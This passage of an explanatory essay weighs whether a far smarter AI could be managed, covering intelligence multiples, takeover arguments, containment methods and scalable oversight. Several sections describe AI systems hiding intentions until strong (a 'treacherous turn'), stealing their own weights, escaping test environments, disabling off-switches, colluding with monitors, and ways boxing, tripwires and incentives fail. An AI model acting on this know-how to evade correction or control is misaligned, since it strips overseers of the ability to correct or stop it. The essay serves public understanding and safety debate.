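points for every point the weaker one scores, with a draw counting as half a point each. Odds of 100 to 1 therefore correspond to a gap of 800 points, and odds of 10,000 to 1 to a gap of 1,600. Magnus Carlsen's highest rating was 2882, which made him a 100-to-1 favourite against a strong club player rated 2082. Few people would conclude that he was 100 times as intelligent. Elo ratings form an interval scale, so it would also be a mistake to divide one by the other and call him 1.4 times as good.

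The odds apply only to the contest that produced them. Two competent adults will always draw at noughts and crosses, however much they differ in intelligence. The length of the contest matters too. A player who wins 60% of single games is a 1.5-to-1 favourite in each, but over a match of 131 games, with no draws, she becomes roughly a 100-to-1 favourite. "100 times better" can therefore describe a small advantage repeated over many games. A machine that is only slightly better than people at each round might almost always win a long struggle made up of many separate rounds.

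### Son's goldfish

Son's comparison of people with goldfish refers to neuron counts. In Seoul he said that the human brain and the goldfish's differ "10,000 times", RTÉ reported. Financial News quotes him as saying that the coming change is one of hardware, not of training or experience. In Tokyo in October 2023, according to Kita City's *アントレプレナーの生き方（5）* (2024), a Japanese profile of him, he had said that intelligence depends on hardware, meaning the number of neurons, and on software, meaning learning. He added that a goldfish has about a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a person.

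The ratio is plausible. Neuroscientists estimate that a human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a ten-thousandth of that is 8.6 million, which is in the right range for a small fish. The weak step is inferring intelligence from the number of neurons. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, so if intelligence rose in proportion to neurons, an elephant would be about three times as smart as a person.

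Counting only neurons in the cerebral cortex would put people ahead of elephants but not ahead of long-finned pilot whales. Son could defend that count by pointing out that nearly all of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which is best known for coordinating movement. People have about 16 billion cortical neurons, elephants have fewer than 6 billion, and long-finned pilot whales have about 37 billion. A goldfish has no cortex of the mammalian kind, so Son also could not derive his figure of 10,000 from cortical neurons.

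The neuron reading doesn't fit his other remarks either. In June 2024 he told shareholders that "one times" was ordinary and "ten times" was a genius, according to the Japanese transcript, SoftBank Group's *第44回定時株主総会* (2024). No genius has ten times as many neurons as other people. In 2017 he predicted that the number of "brain cells" in chips would surpass the number of neurons in the human brain in 2018, according to Fortune (2017). Even if it did, the AI of 2018 was far below human intelligence. He later wrote more cautiously, in SoftBank Group's *It all began with a photo*, that processing power and speed "may translate into raw intelligence".

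He also changed the comparison halfway through his 2023 talk. He forecast AI with 10,000 times the combined wisdom of humanity, but illustrated the gap by comparing one person with one goldfish.

Other physical units give stranger results. In June 2025 the *New York Times* reported that Meta was preparing a laboratory, later led by Wang, to pursue AI that exceeds the powers of the human brain. The neuroscientist Dean Burnett replied that the phrase was "functionally meaningless". In *This article is more powerful than the human brain*, Burnett (2025) pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, so any working language model already exceeds it in the literal sense of power. By the same standard, a 2,000-watt kettle is 100 times as powerful as a brain. Computing power is a more sensible unit, since models tend to improve with more of it. But Genewein and colleagues think that even if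 computing power keeps growing exponentially, abilities could grow anywhere between linearly and exponentially, so a hundredfold increase in computing power has no fixed equivalent in intelligence.

Son has also offered a multiple that passes the check. *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity* (Son, 2024) says that superintelligence could reduce traffic accidents to a ten-thousandth of today's level. Accidents have a true zero, and people can count them. About 1.2 million people die on the world's roads each year, so a proportional fall in deaths would leave about 120. This is a far clearer promise than a machine 10,000 times smarter than people. But keeping it wouldn't prove that the machine was that much smarter, because safety doesn't rise in proportion to intelligence; seat belts, for example, prevent many deaths without any intelligence.

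### DeepMind's definition without a multiple

Genewein and colleagues compare AI with groups of people instead of using multiples of intelligence. They define superintelligence as AI that exceeds large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks in virtually all areas of human activity. As a rough guide, it should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and should take at most a tenth of the time. An entire specialized research field has about that many people. With 20,000 experts, the AI would have at most one year to outperform 200,000 person-years of human work.

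These numbers count people and years, so they have true zeros. Under the definition, the experts may use only the technology and knowledge of 2010, because otherwise they could, in principle, build a superintelligence to solve the problem, and no machine could ever outperform them. The machine must also beat the best result the group could achieve under any arrangement, including leaving the job to its most talented member, so it can't qualify just because the group is badly organized.

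The definition excludes a system that is superhuman at only one thing, such as AlphaGo. It also excludes a system that matches experts in every field without surpassing them, which Genewein and colleagues place between AGI (for them, roughly the median human) and superintelligence. They considered a stricter rule, under which a system becomes superintelligent once a large group of people can no longer improve its results by working with it. They rejected it partly because it could suggest that people would be obsolete, when people would still be needed to direct the system towards results they find worthwhile.

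The main weakness is that nobody can run the contest, which would require 20,000 experts to work for ten years without any tool invented since 2010. Researchers could instead choose problems that a field solved between 2010 and 2020 and give a system only what people knew at the start, but the answers are already in the training data of today's models. The Riemann Hypothesis avoids this difficulty, since mathematicians had failed to prove it for far longer than ten years. But it is a single problem, and a specialist guided Claude. Evidence for or against superintelligence in this sense will have to come from many such cases in many fields.

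The definition also sets only a threshold. A system is superintelligent whether it outperforms the experts slightly or by a wide margin, and the definition gives no way to express the difference.

### A gap too wide to follow

The best defence of "100 times smarter" is that nobody should take the number as a measurement. Son came close to saying this himself. He told shareholders in 2024 that he had chosen 10,000 on his own and thought he was the only person to name a figure. A hundred would do as well, he said, because no genius could compete with either. He also stressed that he didn't mean the intelligence of 10,000 people added together, which rules out the collective reading. (Elsewhere he expects superintelligence to emerge from a network of AGI models that stimulate one another, so its parts would form a collective even if its thinking did not resemble one.)

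This leaves a claim about quality, that the machine would be so far ahead that people couldn't follow its reasoning. Son began his 2023 talk by asking whether a goldfish could be taught to understand "abc". A goldfish that thought 10,000 times as fast still couldn't, and neither could 10,000 goldfish. In this sense, Son's forecast and Wang's warning describe the same situation. The claim is serious even without a ratio. Aguirre asks how people could control something they can neither understand nor predict.

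People can fail to follow an argument for very different reasons. A chess player can't predict a stronger computer's moves, or she would play as well as it does, but after the game she can often work out why they were good. Most adults can't follow a proof in number theory, though some of them could after several years of study. A goldfish will never learn the alphabet. The Riemann Hypothesis is still unproven, but if a proof seemed beyond human understanding at first, mathematicians might soon begin to shorten and explain it.

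People disagree about whether any machine could leave humans in the goldfish's position. If Hassabis and Musk are right about how much a brain could learn, humans could in principle understand any idea, and a superintelligence would differ from them less than they differ from goldfish. LeCun disagrees, and Yampolskiy quotes LeCun's favourite thought experiment, in which a surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and reconnects its million fibres in a random but fixed order. All the information from the eye would still reach the brain, but LeCun is sure that the child would never learn to see normally. Nobody has tried this, so the thought experiment illustrates his view of the brain's limits but doesn't prove it.

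It may not matter in practice who wins this debate, because an explanation that takes 500 years to read is as useless to a supervisor as one that nobody could ever understand. Supervisors need to tell good arguments from bad ones in the time they have, and researchers can test whether people can do this with existing systems. The results will vary by subject and depend on how well the machine explains itself. People may also fail at this long before AI is 100 times smarter by any measure. Number theorists aren't 100 times smarter than most adults, yet most adults can't tell whether a number theorist's proof is sound.

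## The view that a far smarter system could not be managed

People can control a machine without understanding its reasoning, just as patients can refuse an operation even though few of them can follow their surgeon's reasoning. Anyone who thinks a far smarter system would be unmanageable therefore needs a further argument about what the system would do when people tried to correct or stop it.

Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, told an audience in Manchester in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that people should expect them to take control at some stage. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, reasons in *If We Succeed* (2022) that intelligence gives people power over other species. If people build machines with far more of it, they will have to keep power forever over entities more powerful than themselves. Having to do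 this forever makes the task much harder. If a safeguard had a 1% chance of failing each year, and one failure were irreversible, people would have about an even chance of losing control within 69 years.

### The argument in four premises

Writers present the argument in different ways, but most versions share these premises:

1. The system has goals, in the sense that it reliably acts to bring about some outcomes and not others.
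2. Its goals differ from those of the people in charge.
3. The system can foresee their attempts to correct it or switch it off, has a reason to prevent them, and can take countermeasures.
4. If the system is far enough ahead of people, its countermeasures succeed.

A system can have goals, including the wrong ones, at any level of intelligence. A weak chess program tries to win just as a strong one does. Foreseeing correction takes some intelligence, but a system doesn't need superhuman ability to work out that it will fail at its task if someone switches it off. In 2026, existing models escaped from test environments. Only the claim that a system's countermeasures against correction will succeed depends mainly on how much smarter it is than people, and nobody has shown how large that gap would have to be.

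One version of this argument doesn't require AI to be much smarter than people. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that people would be in trouble if AI systems with only human-like abilities in research and planning worked together to overthrow humanity. The systems' advantage would come from large numbers and good coordination instead of superior intelligence. The argument assumes that the systems want to overthrow people, which is a separate question.

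### Where the wrong goals would come from

Russell traces the danger to what he calls the standard model of AI, in which people specify an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it, but people rarely manage to specify everything they care about. His *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019) gives the example of a social-media algorithm that learned to get more clicks by manipulating what its users wanted.

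Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Under this "orthogonality thesis", making a system more intelligent wouldn't correct its objective. Russell gives the example that making a self-driving car a better driver won't lead it to refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that a program clever enough to subvert society would have to understand that it was causing people problems. Russell replies that the program might understand this perfectly well but would have no reason to avoid those problems if its objective didn't cover them.

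Today's language models don't fit the standard model neatly, because nobody writes their goals down. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president, therefore make a different argument in *If anyone builds it, everyone dies* (2025). They argue that engineers grow an AI instead of crafting it. Training adjusts hundreds of billions of numbers until the model performs well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what the model is trying to do. They also argue that training a mind to succeed amounts to training it to want things. Their example is Stockfish, a leading chess program, which defends its pieces and lays traps as if it wanted to win, whether or not it feels anything.

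Training may give a model different goals from the ones its trainers intended. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares compares training with human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who passed on their genes, but it gave them a taste for certain foods rather than a desire to eat whatever would best serve that end. Some of these preferences are oddly specific, such as liking ice cream frozen rather than melted. Such tastes served their purpose until people could fill supermarkets with sweets. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that a small mismatch in the training environment became a large one after a "technological upgrade", and he expects the same of AI that seems helpful today.

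Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker have objected that a machine would have no urge to preserve itself or dominate others unless people built one in. Russell replies that a machine would acquire such drives anyway, as steps towards whatever objective it has, because it can't achieve anything once it is switched off. This is a good answer to the idea that only an emotional machine would resist being switched off. It is less convincing for a machine with a limited task, which may have little to gain from surviving once the task is finished. The argument is strongest for systems that pursue open-ended goals over long periods, and AI companies are trying to build such agents because they could be very profitable.

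### Switching it off

Many AI researchers have told Russell that people could always switch off a dangerous machine. He answers that a superintelligent machine would already have thought of this and taken steps to prevent it. He compares "just switch it off" to telling someone to beat AlphaGo by putting stones on the right squares, which is correct advice that a weaker player can't follow.

Yudkowsky and Soares add practical reasons in *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on their book's website. The most powerful models run in company data centres, and companies don't like to turn off a source of revenue. When developers saw models planning to steal their own weights (the numbers that make up a model), they found reasons to dismiss each incident. A smarter system, they argue, would hide its intentions until it could copy itself elsewhere, perhaps to a data centre in a rogue state or to stolen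 computers. By the time anyone tried to shut it down, other copies would exist.

Bostrom called this pattern of cooperating while weak and rebelling when strong a "treacherous turn". If he is right that it could happen, good behaviour during tests is poor evidence of good goals, since a system with bad goals would behave well too. The prediction is also hard to test because it fits both good and bad behaviour, so it needs other evidence, such as signs that weaker systems try to deceive people and do it badly.

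Bostrom considered several ways to limit what a system can do, besides ways to give it better goals. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, summarize them:

- **Boxing** cuts the system off from the outside world. Complete isolation would make it useless, and even a narrow channel for its answers would let it influence whoever reads them.
- **Incentives** make the system depend on rewards that people control. It might not trust them to pay, and might secure the rewards by other means.
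- **Stunting** gives it poor hardware or data, which sacrifices the ability people wanted.
- **Tripwires** shut it down automatically when it does something dangerous, which works only if it can't find them first.

These weaknesses don't show that a combination of methods would fail. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that the takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book depends on a series of lapses by people. Sable, their fictional AI, reasons in a language its developers can't interpret, steals its own weights and gains access to biology laboratories. Kraus argues that more cautious developers and better security could have stopped it at each stage, and that cheap language models could check everything such a system writes for signs of malice. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that people wouldn't know how to keep the monitors on their side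 either, so the monitors might cooperate with the AI they were supposed to watch.

Russell, Yudkowsky and Soares all qualify their claims. Russell thinks people could keep control of machines built differently, to be uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding. They argue that people don't know how to manage a far smarter system, which leaves open whether people could eventually learn.

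### Predicting the winner without predicting the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can be confident a superintelligence would win even though nobody can foresee what it would do. They distinguish hard calls from easy calls, as Steven Adler's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains. It is hard to predict the path of each molecule in a glass of water, but easy to predict that an ice cube in the glass will melt. Similarly, nobody can say which moves Stockfish will play against an amateur, but everyone knows it will win.

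*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* puts the Elo rating of AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, at about 3500. That is 618 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak, so AlphaZero would be expected to score about 35 points for every point he scored. A spectator who barely knows the rules can make this forecast, but it rests on a long record of games between players of known strength, and the ice cube forecast rests on well-tested physics. No such record exists for conflicts between people and a superintelligence. The chess example shows that one can predict a winner without predicting the moves, but it doesn't show that the winner of such a conflict would be easy to predict.

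Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that chess is a poor model of the world because both players see the whole board, the rules are simple enough for a program to look many moves ahead, and the players start with equal resources. An AI that wanted to take over would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies.

In chess, extra pieces can offset a gap in skill. A pawn is worth roughly 200 Elo points, though this estimate is less reliable for several pawns at once. If AlphaZero gave Carlsen three extra pawns, the 618-point gap between them would shrink to about 18, and the game would be nearly even. A stronger program could give away more. But even a program that played perfectly could not save a lone king against a king and queen if its opponent knew the standard technique. Skill can therefore make up for a large disadvantage, but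 even a very large gap in intelligence doesn't guarantee victory from every starting position.

Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a patient AI could choose when to act against people. It could be useful for years while it gained money, computers and access, and act only when its position was good. They can also point out that it wouldn't have to be perfect. Stockfish beats every human opponent, even though it can misjudge a position. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* describes a position that the program evaluated as winning, although its extra material could never produce more than a draw.

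Understanding AI's other objection is that a person can get about a 50% chance of beating a chess program by running a copy of it and playing the copy's moves. People facing a rogue AI could likewise ask other AI systems for help. This works in chess because the copy doesn't help the other side. Against a rogue AI, people would need at least one system that was nearly as capable and reliably on their side. If they could build one, the claim that every such system would have the wrong goals would be false, so the strength of the objection depends on how likely alignment is to succeed. The objection also assumes that the leading system isn't far ahead of all the others.

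### Gorillas and ants

Gorillas are much stronger than people, yet their survival as a species now depends on what people decide. Humans and gorillas separated only about 10 million years ago, so a difference that evolution produced fairly quickly was enough to give people this power. Russell calls the corresponding worry about AI the gorilla problem. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, quotes his question of whether people can "maintain their supremacy and autonomy" among machines with substantially greater intelligence.

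Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, argued that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept because intelligence has many dimensions. Russell replies that chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, so by Kelly's reasoning it would be meaningless to call people smarter than chimpanzees. People can still clear chimpanzees' habitat. Russell himself thinks a single scale of intelligence doesn't apply to AI. The chimpanzee example shows that his argument doesn't depend on one, since one species can dominate another without being better at everything or smarter by any particular multiple.

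Connor Leahy, an AI safety researcher, compares a person who asks what a superintelligence might do with an ant trying to predict human behaviour. In International Business Times UK's *AI Whistleblower Warns Superintelligence Could Overtake Human Control by 2027*, he says that ants vastly outnumber people, but people always find a way to win, using tools that no ant could understand. "Always" is too strong, since people have spent decades failing to get rid of fire ants in the southern United States. Ants survive partly because they are small, numerous and rarely worth the trouble of removing, but they have no say in where people build roads. The comparison supports Leahy's claim that people would lose control better than it supports a forecast that they would all die.

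Geoffrey Hinton concludes from such cases that less intelligent things rarely control more intelligent ones. Managers often supervise people cleverer than themselves, but the gap between a manager and her cleverest employee is tiny compared with the gap between a person and a gorilla. The manager and employee also both need wages, obey the same laws and want many of the same things. Hinton's exception is a baby, who can control its mother because she cares about it, and his proposal for safe AI starts from that case.

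An important difference between gorillas and AI developers is that gorillas had no part in making people. They didn't choose what early humans learned, test them or discard the ones that behaved badly, all of which AI developers do with their systems. Kraus makes the same point about Soares's comparison with evolution, which had no engineer watching who could pause it and try something else. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* suggests that training an AI is more like breeding dogs from wolves, because developers choose both the text a model learns from and the behaviour they reward.

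Boudry and Friederich develop the comparison with domestication in reply to Dan Hendrycks, who argued that competition between AI companies would act like natural selection and favour selfish, power-seeking systems. They argue that selection by people with foresight can favour docility and obedience, even in a ruthless market. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems could be a grave danger if they escaped human supervision and reproduced by themselves, as feral animals do. They set aside Russell's argument that self-preservation is a useful step towards almost any goal. A domesticated machine might still resist being switched off for that reason.

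Dogs are good evidence that breeders can shape an animal's motives, but no breeder has had to judge an animal smarter than herself. A machine that understood the selection process could behave well in order to pass, hiding the kind of flaw that a dog reveals by biting. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers can safely test only an AI too weak to kill them, and that the first AI able to kill them will operate under different conditions. They compare trusting the earlier tests to sending a spacecraft to Mars after testing it only on Earth.

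Kraus doubts such a sharp break will occur. If each generation of AI is only slightly more capable than the last, developers could use one to help align the next and correct their methods along the way. Whether human design makes the decisive difference therefore depends partly on how suddenly the gap opens. A very large gap that people reached in small steps, with working checks at each step, might be safer than a modest gap that appeared all at once.

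### How likely its holders think disaster is

Hinton told BBC Newsnight in September 2026 that it would not be unreasonable to put the risk of human extinction from AI in the next ten years at 10%, according to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He said AI could cause chaos just by talking to people, and could also design viruses or launch devastating cyberattacks. He also said in the interview that nobody knows how to estimate the risk, and he has told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "just making a wild guess". His figure is therefore best read as a claim that the danger is too large to ignore. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk above 10% over the same period and said the company does not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence.

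These numbers don't measure how likely a far smarter system is to be unmanageable. Hinton's 10% combines the chance that dangerous AI arrives within ten years with the chance that it then kills everyone. If he thought it had a 50% chance of arriving in that period, his estimate would imply a 20% chance of extinction if it did arrive. The chance of losing control would be higher, because a machine could take over and leave people alive.

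Yudkowsky is far more certain. Kraus reports that he once told a *New York Times* columnist that the columnist had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If each of the four premises had an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others, there would be only a 41% chance that all four were true. To reach 99.5%, each would need to be about 99.9% likely, even if somebody was sure to build the system. The premises aren't independent, since evidence that developers can't detect hidden goals, for example, would make several of them more likely at once. But a person can find every premise plausible and still be much closer to Hinton's view than to Yudkowsky's.

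### What computability theory rules out

In a 2021 journal article, Alfonseca and colleagues argue that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle, because there is a limit to what any computer can work out.

The limit comes from Turing's halting problem. Some programs finish and others run forever, and Turing proved that no procedure can take every possible program and input and always determine correctly which will happen. Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect test for harm would solve this impossible problem:

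1. Suppose that a checker could take any program and any input and always determine whether running them would harm people.
2. Take any program *T* with an input *I*, and write a new program that first runs *T* on *I*, sealed off from the world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program causes harm if *T* finishes, and causes none if *T* runs forever.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether *T* finishes. Since no procedure can determine this in every case, the checker can't exist.

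The proof is valid, but it concerns a checker that must be right about every possible program. It doesn't prevent anyone from showing that a particular program is safe, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. Alfonseca and colleagues also count a system as containable only if a control strategy blocks its harmful actions and allows all the others. The proof doesn't rule out a more cautious checker that blocks everything it can't prove safe, though such a checker would also stop some harmless actions.

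Their own example shows that a problem no general procedure can solve can still be solved in particular cases. A busy beaver is a very simple program that writes as many symbols as possible for its size before it stops, and no general procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. When they wrote, the best-known candidate with five internal states stopped after 47,176,870 steps, and about 40 rivals remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all the remaining cases and proved that this candidate was the busy beaver for five states.

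*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (Fox, 2024) disputes a further argument in the paper. Rice's theorem states that no general procedure can decide any non-trivial property of what programs compute. Alfonseca and colleagues applied it to properties of machines and concluded that people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence had arrived. Fox points out that the theorem covers only the relationship between a program's inputs and outputs, not how the program works inside. For example, whether a machine has exactly ten internal states is a non-trivial question, but anyone can answer it by counting. If safety depends partly on a machine's internal design, Rice's theorem doesn't show that checking for it is impossible. Fox's correction doesn't affect the proof from the halting problem, which doesn't use Rice's theorem.

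Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate the reply that engineers could limit themselves to building programs they can verify, as they already do for some safety-critical software, such as train scheduling. But they argue that a superintelligence would have to take in the state of the whole world to help with epidemics or climate change, and that existing verification methods can't handle anything so complex. This may well be true, but it is a judgment about engineering and not part of the theorem.

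The theorem also doesn't depend on how smart the machine is. Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that it applies to the software on an ordinary phone, which people use every day without a proof that it is safe. They doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, but concede that computability theory can't settle the question.

A developer could avoid the theorem by requiring a system to prove that each action is safe before taking it. A small program can routinely check a finished proof. But a proof can only establish something that people have stated exactly, and nobody has an exact definition of harm to people. Alfonseca and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that someone could write one. Without one, a system could prove that it had met every condition people had specified and still do something terrible that those conditions didn't cover.

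## The view that a far smarter system could be managed

People who expect to manage a far smarter system usually argue that nobody will have to outwit it, because people can build AI that has no ambitions of its own, consists of many limited parts, works under the supervision of other machines, or cares what happens to people. Some of these ideas become weaker as the gap in intelligence between the system and people grows, while others hardly depend on it.

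### Intelligence without ambition

Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, is sure that machines will one day match people in every field, but he doubts that they will want power. "Intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate," he told the *Financial Times*, according to CoinGeek, adding that the two aren't linked even in humans. The Decoder reports his example that the smartest person in a company doesn't automatically become the boss. He thinks a separate drive pushes people to seek rank, and that some people have much more of it than others.

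In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun predicts that AI will work like a staff of diligent research assistants. The assistants may be better than people at solving individual problems, but "we will still be their boss". He expects scientists to direct AI for a long time as a professor directs a PhD student, by suggesting an area and asking the student to come back with something interesting. He notes that a PhD student, unlike AI, is supposed to become independent eventually.

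LeCun doesn't think today's language models are a good basis for this. Developers can train a model on expert answers to common questions, but the supply of possible questions is endless, so a model that seemed brilliant can suddenly fail on a prompt that nobody prepared it for. He wants to replace such models with systems that plan. At the centre would be a world model, which takes the present state of the world and a possible action and predicts the next state. People would specify a goal, and the system would search for actions that lead to it. He would also build in guardrails, according to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. One can write the design as an optimization problem:

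choose actions *a*(0), …, *a*(*T*−1) to minimize C(*s*(*T*)),

where *s*(*t*+1) = f(*s*(*t*), *a*(*t*)) and g(*s*(*t*)) ≤ 0 at every step

Here *s*(*t*) is the state of the world at time *t*, f is the world model, and C measures how far the final state is from the goal. The guardrail g might be the amount by which a robot arm exceeds a safe speed near a person. A plan that breaks the guardrail doesn't count as a solution, however well it achieves the goal. A more intelligent system would have a more accurate world model, so it would better predict when a plan would break a guardrail. LeCun compares the remaining risk to that of flying.

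Russell's reply, that almost any objective gives a machine a reason to preserve itself, applies to this design too. Suppose a job takes ten days and there is a 2% chance each day that somebody switches the system off for good. The system will finish the job about 82% of the time. A plan that starts by disabling the switch will finish more often, so the search will select it unless a guardrail forbids it, even if the system has no wish to dominate. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* quotes Geoffrey Hinton's 2025 argument that AI agents "will very quickly develop two subgoals, if they're smart". One is to stay alive and the other is to get more control, since money, computers and access are useful for almost any goal.

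LeCun could add a guardrail against touching the switch, but the system might then talk its owner out of using the switch. Engineers would have to anticipate every such workaround. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, illustrates the difficulty with Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human. The law leaves unclear whether psychological harm counts, and what a robot should do when instructions conflict.

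A more powerful search makes gaps in the rules more dangerous. If one plan in a million exploits a gap, a system that examines 1,000 plans at random has a 0.1% chance of finding one, while a system that examines ten million is almost certain to. LeCun is probably right that intelligence doesn't create ambition at any level, but his guardrails would have to become more complete the further the system's intelligence exceeded ours. His comparison with flying is too comforting for the same reason. Engineers made aircraft safe partly by investigating crashes, and they didn't have to contend with a system whose search could find weak points in their designs.

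### Many services instead of one agent

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thinks people can use superhuman abilities without building a superhuman agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a growing collection of AI services. Each would do a bounded task, such as designing a spacecraft part, with limited time and computing power, and one service would develop new ones. Drexler argued that together they could do whatever a general-purpose agent could, so such agents "offer no compelling value".

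Translation is one of Drexler's examples. A system with superhuman knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry would translate better, but its task would still be to turn one text into another. Acquiring money or avoiding shutdown wouldn't improve the translation, and developers who trained the system for quality and efficiency would be training it not to waste effort on anything else. Drexler supports his view with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which others use as a warning. If almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, then a very intelligent system can have a small, short-term goal.

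He also separates competence from learning. A brilliant scientist who lost the ability to form new memories would still be brilliant, and developers can likewise release a version of a system that doesn't change as people use it. GPT-5 lost ten points on the ten-domain AGI score because it can't store memories, but Drexler sees this as an advantage, since a system that stays the same is easier to test and predict.

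Even rapid improvement in AI wouldn't require an agent that rewrites itself. AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as inventing training methods, writing benchmarks and designing chips. A different service could speed up each task while people decided which products to build with the results.

In January 2025 Drexler restated his proposal in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, comparing it to the way large organizations work. Competing models would propose plans and criticize each other's proposals. People would choose a plan with advice from other models, specialized systems would carry out the steps within a budget, and other systems would monitor the work and report to people. His later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World* claims that this arrangement would still work if every component were superintelligent. It notes that organizations that work this way have sent spacecraft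 to the Moon, although no one person understood everything involved.

The main objection is that companies will want agents anyway. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that an agent can decide which data to collect, how long to think and when to use other software, so agents will be more intelligent and more profitable than tools. Yudkowsky and Soares add in *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on their book's website, that AI companies are deliberately building agents because customers want them. Some of those customers will have goals with no natural end rather than a need for a bounded service, such as an investor who tells a system to earn as much money as it can.

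A tool might even recommend that it be allowed to act on its own. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of asking an AI for the best plan that uses only the resources its owner controls. The AI is one of those resources, and it may be far better than people at carrying out plans, so the best plan may be to let it act.

People may also be tempted to remove human approval because it slows work down. If an AI needs an hour for a piece of work and a manager needs a day to approve it, skipping the approval makes the process 25 times as fast. Drexler accepts that markets and wars will push people to hand over quick tactical decisions. He thinks the pressure is much weaker for strategic decisions, where mistakes do more harm and leaders usually have time to consider advice.

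Drexler conceded in 2019 that people would probably build dangerous AI agents "unless actively prevented", that advanced AI services would make this easier, and that no clear line separates a safe service from an unsafe agent. He hopes the services will come first and help people defend themselves. His argument shows that people could use very capable AI without creating one powerful agent. That is a good reason to try, but it doesn't show that every company will choose this approach.

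A bounded translator could remain safe however much it knew. When the gap in intelligence is very large, the weak point is the person who chooses between plans. If she can't understand any of the plans, she depends on her AI advisers, and Drexler's proposal works only if she can get honest advice from them.

### Why checking is easier than producing

A supervisor doesn't need to be able to do a job to judge it. LeCun told Manyika that AI researchers have long divided problem-solving into searching for a solution and checking whether a proposed one is good. Searching is often much harder. A salesman who has to visit 20 cities and return home can choose from about 60 million billion routes, but anyone can check whether a proposed route is shorter than 1,000 kilometres by adding up 20 distances.

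The four-colour theorem, a more impressive case, states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two neighbouring regions match. Mathematicians took from 1852 to 1976 to prove it, and in 2005 a program with no mathematical insight confirmed a formal version of the proof. The gap in intelligence between the prover and the checker makes no difference to this kind of check, because the checker doesn't need to know how anyone found the answer. Drexler expects AI to write software along with proofs that it works, which can be checked in the same way.

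The salesman's problem also shows where checking becomes hard. Adding up distances can show that a route is under 1,000 kilometres, but not that it is the shortest, because that also depends on the length of every other route. Similarly, it is much easier for a trial to show that a drug lowers blood pressure than to show that it never does serious harm. Supervisors of a superintelligence would mostly need the harder kind of assurance, since they would want to know that a plan had no disastrous side effects.

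LeCun said computers can check proofs and programs, but more often a person has to judge whether an output is good. Judging office work is easier than doing it, but not by a huge margin. In OpenAI's GDPval study, experts took about a quarter as long to review a task as to do it, and they often disagreed about the result. A very persuasive system could make human ratings even less reliable by making bad work look good.

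### A chain of supervisors

Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let weaker supervisors judge the work of stronger systems. One approach is to divide a large gap in ability into small ones. People would first check a system only slightly more capable than themselves until they had good reason to trust it. That system would then help them check a slightly better one by testing its work, pointing out mistakes and explaining difficult steps. People can often recognize a flaw they could never have found themselves when someone points it out. Once they trusted the second system, it would help them check a third, and so on.

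Suppose capability can be meaningfully measured in multiples, and each supervisor can judge a system twice as capable as itself. Seven doublings cover a 100-fold gap, and only fourteen cover a 10,000-fold gap. If each step independently succeeds 98% of the time and any failure ruins the whole chain, the chain succeeds 87% of the time with seven steps and 75% with fourteen. At 90% per step, these figures fall to 48% and 23%. The reliability of each step therefore matters more than whether the final gap is 100-fold or 10,000-fold.

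Real failures might not be independent. A later system could find a flaw that earlier checks missed, which would make the chain safer than this calculation suggests. But a system with a hidden flaw could also approve successors that shared it, and every later check would then appear to succeed. The chain also needs a trustworthy system at the start, steps small enough for each supervisor to manage, and enough time to check each generation before the next arrives. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) begins with the claim that AI safety "will not be solved on its own", and greater capability does not guarantee these conditions. Researchers have begun to test single steps with existing models, but no experiment can yet include a supervisor or a system far more capable than people.

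Drexler thinks people could start without a trustworthy system. They could ask many untrusted systems the same question and have other systems check the answers for deception. If ten checkers each have a 30% chance of spotting a deception, at least one will spot it about 97% of the time if their chances are independent, but only 30% of the time if they all miss the same deceptions.

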